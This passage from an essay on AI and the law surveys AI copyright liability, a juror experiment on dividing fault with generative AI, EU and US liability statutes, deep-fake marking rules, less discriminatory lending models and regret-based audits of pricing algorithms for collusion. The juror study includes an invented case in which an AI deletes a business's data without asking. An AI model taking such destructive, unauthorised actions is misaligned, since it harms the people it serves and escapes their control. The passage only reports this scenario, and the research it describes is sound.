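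Goodyear proposes that courts treat the AI system as a legal person and as the direct infringer. Because the system has no money, the practical effect is on developers and users. As Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann note in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), the longer version of their supply-chain paper, nobody can be indirectly liable unless somebody infringed directly. Treating the AI as the direct infringer satisfies that requirement. The developer would then be liable if it encouraged infringement, or if it learned of a specific problem and did nothing to prevent similar outputs, a rule Goodyear calls notice-and-revision. Swift could collect nothing from a developer that corrected the problem after her first complaint. A user would be liable for encouraging the system to infringe.

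Shane might be at greater risk of liability than the essay suggests. Even if the AI is responsible for the lyrics, he recorded and uploaded the song, which looks like ordinary direct infringement. Goodyear also relies on the Copyright Office's refusal to register AI output on the ground that users and developers do not control the expression. But a person can infringe with much less control than authorship requires, for example by photocopying a novel without contributing any expression.

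The magazine published two replies in *AI and Copyright Law* (Winter 2025). In one, a management professor at New York University would keep responsibility with users, who can check for plagiarism before they publish. The other, by a law professor at the University of Texas, is the stronger objection. The law professor argues that corporate personhood lets investors pool resources, whereas AI personhood would only excuse people from responsibility. Waiting for complaints also lets developers ignore risks they could have reduced when they designed the system. But strict liability would make them block too many lawful uses, because they bear the cost of infringement and receive only part of the public benefit. The professor therefore recommends a negligence rule, under which developers would pay if they failed to take reasonable design precautions. *Unsettled Law* (2024) credits a similar proposal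 to Oren Bracha of the same university.

The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Cox v. Sony Music* has since made notice-and-revision much harder to adopt. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the decision limits contributory infringement, the main form of indirect liability, to two theories from earlier cases: inducing infringement and providing a service tailored to it. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* points out that knowing about infringement and failing to act is no longer enough. Goodyear's rule would punish exactly that conduct. If a court named Claude as the infringer today and Anthropic ignored Swift's complaint, she might have nobody to collect from.

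She could still try the separate rule for companies that profit from infringement they have the power to stop. Otherwise, Congress would probably have to create the duty, and the same is true of the Texas professor's negligence rule. Meta has already cited *Cox* in a suit brought by Entrepreneur Media, according to Banner Witcoff's *The Supreme Court Clarifies Intent is the Touchstone for Contributory Copyright Liability*. Copyright owners now have more reason to argue that the developer is the direct infringer. In 2024, a Chinese court accepted a claim against an AI provider over images of the superhero Ultraman.

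### Where jurors put the AI's share of the blame

Goodyear's idea may be closer to popular intuition than to current law. In a November preprint, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors in invented accident cases involving generative AI. Each person judged two of four cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of a business's data. They first divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again without the AI.

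Of the 190 people who passed an attention check in both cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI in at least one case. Participants blamed the AI more often when the company had contributed to the harm. The AI received some blame in about 40% of answers on the manuscript and 37% on the lost data, but 16% on the kidnapping and 10% on the weight-loss plan. Some participants regarded the AI as independent. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting files without asking and saw no separate reason to blame the company. Another gave it 35% in the same case but noted that the AI could delete only what the company's settings allowed.

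Three participants happened to give identical first answers about the manuscript and then did different things with the AI's 15%:

| Answer | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer, participant 167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | n/a |
| Second answer, participant 99 | 12% | 47% | 41% | n/a |
| Second answer, participant 33 | 25% | 30% | 45% | n/a |

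Most US states reduce a victim's compensation in proportion to the victim's share of fault. On a $100,000 loss, the victim would receive $90,000 under participant 167's division of fault and $75,000 under participant 33's, although nobody had learned anything new about what the victim did.

Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage and measure it in two ways. Under the first measure, the company should absorb the AI's whole share, and blame leaked to the victim, the user or both in 71 of 97 answers (73%). Participant 99 counts as a case of leakage under this measure, despite only scaling up the other three shares proportionally until they totalled 100%. The second measure uses proportional scaling as the baseline, and blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27%), to the user alone in 13, the victim alone in 10 and both in 3.

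The 27% is better evidence that people moved blame towards the victim or user, though it may still be too high. No comparison group answered twice with the AI still on the list, so some participants may have changed their answers for reasons other than its removal. Participants also answered alone online, while jurors hear evidence and deliberate.

A court could prevent leakage by treating the AI like an employee, whose share of fault passes to the employer. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. Joint and several liability lets a victim collect the entire award from one defendant, even if the others cannot pay.

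The experiment also tested whether people change their findings of fault when they learn of such thresholds. Few did, and those who did gave other reasons for the change. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that states could apply joint and several liability to careless deployers and users of generative AI without much risk that jurors would adjust their findings to defeat it.

### Current liability statutes

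The European Union has removed the need to prove fault in some cases. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to defective products, including software and AI systems, that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but courts can order the company to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. This could help someone hurt by a self-driving car whose software they cannot analyse. The directive would not help Dana or Taylor Swift, because it covers injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files, but not a refused loan or a copied song. It also would not compensate the business in the data-loss case.

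A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in claims that the product rules do not cover. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, which leaves those claims mostly to national law.

Since January 1, 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Goodyear's fiction would therefore fail as a defence to an ordinary California injury claim, although a state statute cannot change federal copyright law. Defendants may still argue that the victim or another person was at fault, so jurors are in much the same position as Nguyen's participants in the second round. They cannot assign a share of fault to the AI, but they can assign a larger share to the victim.

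Colorado's 2026 act, which replaced the state's earlier AI Act, is narrower. Nguyen and colleagues write that it applies to discrimination claims over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced, and that it divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. If Dana had such a claim, a court might assign part of the fault to a developer that trained one model and never compared it with others, and part to a lender that used the model without testing it.

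## Regulatory duties turned into technical tests

To prevent harm, a regulator needs a rule that companies can test their systems against before anyone sues. Several papers in the 2024 and 2025 proceedings try to turn a legal duty into such a test, or explain why this fails.

### Deep fakes and phone photographs

*What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (Meding and Sorge, 2024), from the 2025 proceedings, applies the EU AI Act's rules on synthetic media to ordinary photographs. The Act defines a deep fake as an image, recording or video that AI has generated or manipulated. It must resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and "falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

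Providers must mark AI-generated or manipulated output, including text, so that software can detect it. Deployers must tell people when they publish a deep fake. The marking duty does not apply to systems that perform "an assistive function for standard editing" or that do not "substantially alter" the data a deployer gives them or its meaning. The Act doesn't define standard editing or substantial alteration.

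These gaps matter because every digital camera alters what it records. Most sensors capture only one of three colours at each pixel, and software estimates the other two. The software also removes noise, corrects lens distortion and sharpens edges. Some Samsung phones add lunar texture when they detect the moon. Meding and Sorge regard such a photo as authentic because the moon really looks like that. But if the phone added the texture to another object by mistake, the result would be a deep fake.

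Google's "best take" feature is harder to classify. It can replace a person's face in a group photo with their face from another shot in the series, so that everyone is smiling. The smile was real and occurred within about ten seconds of the rest of the picture, so most viewers would probably call the photo authentic. But the person might have stopped smiling because the others were laughing at a joke at their expense.

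It is also unclear whether Best Take is standard editing. Like panoramas, which few people object to, it combines several shots, but panoramas don't single out someone's expression. Meding and Sorge conclude that the feature could produce deep fakes that fall outside the exception. Google cannot tell from the Act's wording alone whether it has to mark them.

Meding and Sorge also see a loophole in the words about input data. They read the exception as covering any edit that leaves either the data or the meaning substantially unaltered. To illustrate this, they edited a photograph twice, once by adding a pistol and once by slightly changing the brightness around a hand. Both edits had the same root-mean-square difference from the original, a common measure of how much an image has changed:

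RMS = √[(1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)²],

where xᵢ and yᵢ are a pixel value before and after the edit, and N is the number of values. Changing 1% of the values by 18.3 gives an RMS of 1.83, and so does changing all of them by 1.83. That was the figure for both edited pictures. If the brightness edit is too small to be a substantial alteration of the data, then so is the pistol. Meding and Sorge would delete the reference to input data and keep the one to meaning.

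The loophole depends on an unusual reading of "or". Someone who does not eat meat or fish eats neither, and the exception can likewise be read to cover only edits that substantially alter neither the data nor the meaning. The European Commission (2026) reads it that way in its guidelines of July 20, 2026, under which a significant change to either one counts as substantial, so adding the pistol would require a mark.

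The guidelines also give examples in which removing dust spots or red-eye is exempt, but replacing a face requires a mark. Google's Best Take probably needs one, though Google could argue that the example doesn't cover replacing a person's face with their own from a few seconds earlier. Samsung's moon enhancement probably doesn't need a mark, because filling in pixels for clarity is exempt. The deployer's duty applies only to professional use, so a parent can share a Best Take picture without a label.

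The guidelines also go further than the Act's wording by interpreting "existing" to include whatever could plausibly exist, so a realistic picture of an invented person can be a deep fake. Meding and Sorge thought that marks would in practice have to be visible to people, but the guidelines require only that anyone who wants to check a file can use a detection tool and get a readable answer.

The guidelines are not binding, as Akin Gump's *Guidelines on Transparency Obligations Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out, and the Commission has already changed its mind about some examples. According to the law firm Covington, the May draft required marks on AI translations and on black-and-white photographs colourized by AI, but the final version exempts both.

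The transparency duties have applied since August 2, 2026. Amendments known as the AI Omnibus gave generative systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A code of practice calls for several layers of marking, and following it helps providers show that they comply. The amendments also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, from August 2026 to December 2027 in most cases, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

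### Less discriminatory algorithms

A disparate-impact claim in the US challenges a rule that appears neutral but disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. Suppose a lender's model approves men more often than women. A rejected applicant first proves the disparity, and the lender replies that the model serves a business need, such as predicting default. The applicant can still win by producing an alternative that serves the need equally well with a smaller disparity. Such alternatives often exist, because one training procedure can produce equally accurate models that treat people differently.

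Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) ask how a court should recognize a less discriminatory algorithm in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, also from the 2025 proceedings. They show that measurements on existing data are not enough to identify one. Someone could propose a rule that approves exactly the past borrowers who repaid, plus everyone who applied later. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the old records and show no disparity on the new ones, but be useless to a lender.

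No court would accept that rule, but some ordinary models have a milder form of the same fault because they fit their training data too closely. Engineers detect this by testing a model on data they have held back. By the time of a trial, both sides may have seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm by its expected performance. A court must be able to reasonably project that the alternative will

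1. be at least as accurate as the original model, and
2. have a significantly smaller difference between the groups' selection rates.

The court must also decide which data to use. Suppose two models looked equally good before launch, the lender chose one arbitrarily, and later applications showed that the other would have had a smaller disparity. Laufer and colleagues think data from before the launch is better for deciding whether the lender did something wrong. Later data may be better for deciding which model it should use from now on.

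A lender might object that any fairer model would have to be less accurate. Laufer and colleagues calculate when that is true. They define a model's utility as U = TPR − λ·FPR, where TPR is the share of good borrowers it approves, FPR is the share of bad borrowers it approves, and λ is the weight given to approving bad borrowers. A rule with no disparity and at least the same utility exists exactly when the model's utility is no higher than

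U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and bad borrowers, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the shares of each group who would repay, with BR₁ the larger.

If two groups of 500 people have repayment rates of 60% and 40%, and λ is 1, there are 500 good borrowers and 500 bad ones, and U* = 1 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. A lender that approves 85% of good borrowers and 10% of bad ones has a utility of 0.75, so a rule with equal approval rates could do at least as well. However, the proof assumes perfect advance knowledge of who will repay. It refutes the claim that no fairer rule could exist, but it doesn't show that a lender could build one.

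The lender might object instead that the search is too difficult. Finding out whether any less discriminatory algorithm exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. However, Laufer and colleagues prove that a firm with full information about its applicants can quickly find a model close to the least discriminatory one. The objection is therefore much weaker if the law ignores trivial improvements.

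They also tested a simple search on public data about personal income. They trained 10,000 versions of each type of model, either by resampling the training data or by changing the random seed. They then simulated a firm that tries up to 100 versions, keeps the one with the smallest disparity on one dataset, and uses it on another.

| Type of model | What varied | Change in disparity | Change in utility | How often the search chose the best version |
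|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Data sample | −0.045 | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression | Data sample | −0.017 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest | Random seed | −0.006 | +0.013 | 30% |
| Random forest | Data sample | −0.010 | +0.012 | 37% |

The search reduced disparity in all four tests, but only the random forests clearly kept their utility, and their disparity fell by one percentage point or less. A court might not call that significantly lower. On a smaller set of German credit data, the search made no significant difference. It only chose among random variations, so a method designed to reduce disparity might do better.

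A firm that never tried a search that takes so few resources would struggle to argue that looking for alternatives was too burdensome. But a firm that searches in good faith may still reject the model that later turns out to be the fairest, as happened in more than 60% of the random-forest searches. Laufer and colleagues therefore advise against penalizing firms merely for considering and rejecting such a model.

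Plaintiffs have a harder task because they need the firm's data, an alternative that is more than trivially better, and reasons to expect it to work on new applicants. Repayment records also cover only people who received loans. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test for such incomplete records. The test starts from the assumption that no less discriminatory alternative exists, so inconclusive data would favour the firm.

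Plaintiffs can also expect little help from the federal government. Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, tells agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing such liability from its rules on credit discrimination. The order does not repeal any statute, so private plaintiffs can still sue under employment law, where Congress codified disparate impact in 1991, and under housing law, where the Supreme Court recognized such claims in 2015. Some states also have their own disparate-impact rules.

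### Auditing prices for collusion

US antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing on high prices, but courts generally require evidence of an agreement. In simulations, some pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices high without communicating. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024) propose auditing the prices an algorithm charges. They think the algorithm's source code may reveal little and that a test on simulated data may miss behaviour that appears only in a real market.

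The audit asks whether the seller responded to its competitors in its own interest. In a given round t, a seller with cost c that charges price p and sells x_t(p) units earns

u_t(p) = (p − c) × x_t(p).

Its calibrated regret over T rounds is

R = max_σ (1/T) Σₜ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)],

where p_t is the price it charged in round t and σ is a rule that replaces each price with another, or leaves it unchanged. In words, R is the average extra profit the seller could have made by replacing each of its prices with the best alternative.

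Suppose two sellers have no costs, prices are in whole dollars, and 100 buyers choose the cheaper seller or split evenly if the prices are equal. If both charge $10, each earns $500. Either seller could have earned $900 by charging $9 and winning all 100 buyers, so each has a regret of $400 per round and fails the test. If both charge $1, each earns $50. Charging $2 would lose every buyer, and charging nothing would earn nothing, so the regret is zero and both sellers pass.

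A weaker test would compare the seller's profit with the profit from the best single price. Hartline and colleagues show how a seller could evade it. In their example, one seller can recognize buyers who won't pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same high price as its competitor. No single price would earn more than this combination, so the seller passes the weaker test. But it could have earned more by replacing 0.66 with 0.60, and calibrated regret detects that.

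For each round, the auditor needs the price, the quantity sold and the probability the algorithm gave each possible price, but not the source code or the competitors' records. The probabilities let the auditor estimate sales at prices the seller rarely charged. If an algorithm charges $9 in 5% of rounds and sells 100 units each time, the auditor counts 100 ÷ 0.05 = 2,000 units in those rounds and none in the others, for an average of 100 units per round.

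Such estimates require a lot of data. By the paper's formula, about 290 million rounds are enough for 95% confidence when there are ten possible prices, each used at least 5% of the time, and the regret threshold is 5% of the highest price. Fewer rounds might be enough in practice, but the audit suits busy online markets better than apartment rents.

The original audit also required every possible price to have some chance of being used in every round. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop that requirement. For a price the seller never charges, their audit assumes the highest sales that the data allow. Suppose a seller with no costs sells 50 units at $10 and 60 at $8, but never charges $9. Raising a price does not attract buyers, so the seller could have sold at most 60 units at $9. The audit assumes it would have sold all 60, earning $540,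 which gives a regret of $40 for each round at $10. If the seller would have sold only 52 units at $9, it can show this by occasionally charging that price.

The refined version can also work without the algorithm's exact probabilities. If these change slowly, the auditor can estimate them from how often the seller charged each price over a period.

Neither version needs the seller's exact cost. The auditor considers a range of possible costs and uses the one most favourable to the seller, which can let a collusive price pass. If the sellers charging $10 could plausibly have costs of $8, the auditor would calculate that each earns $100 by staying at $10 and $100 by undercutting to $9, so the regret would be zero.

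Hartline, Wang and Zhang found the same problem in a simulation. Two learning algorithms usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. At the first seller's true cost of 0.1, its estimated regret was about 0.012, twice the example threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.3, it was only about 0.003, or about half the threshold.

They present the audit as a *per se* rule, the antitrust term for a ban that applies without examining a practice's effects. But to set the range of costs, a regulator would have to investigate the market, as courts do under the more flexible rule of reason. A seller can also fail the audit because its algorithm is bad at making money. The authors accept this because better algorithms are easy to obtain.

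### When design cannot fix the problem

*Techno-legal Solutionism* (Angel and boyd, 2024) criticizes laws that demand technical solutions to social problems. Its main example is the Kids Online Safety Act, a US bill that would give online platforms a duty of care towards children. The bill is based on the assumption that better design could remedy harms such as bullying and poor mental health. Angel and boyd argue that companies cannot meet such a demand, and that trying to meet it could hurt some of the children the bill is meant to protect. *Nerd Harder* (2025) extends the criticism to child-safety laws that US states have passed.

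In Techdirt's *The Social Media Moral Panic Is All About Confusing Risks & Harms*, boyd adds that regulation can reduce some risks but cannot eliminate them. A platform can stop strangers from messaging children, for example, but cannot guarantee that classmates will be kind to each other.

The pricing audit largely avoids this criticism because a seller controls its own prices. It also leaves the least to decide in individual cases, since a calculation determines whether each seller passes. Most of the legal judgement comes earlier, when a legislature decides whether to outlaw high regret, which is not illegal in itself today, and a regulator sets the threshold and the range of costs.

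A lender can choose a less discriminatory algorithm, and software can compare it with the original model on existing data. But at trial, the court still has to decide whether the comparison will hold for future applicants and how large an improvement should count. The similarity measure for copyright has a comparable limit, since a judge must choose the background material before anyone can calculate a result.

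The deep-fake rules leave the most questions open. Software can check whether a photograph carries a mark, but a person has to judge whether the edit changed its meaning, and neither the Act nor the guidelines provide a formula for that. The rules also come closest to the problem Angel and boyd describe. Critics cited by Meding and Sorge point out that labels are meant to inform viewers and do little for a person whose face has been put into a pornographic video.
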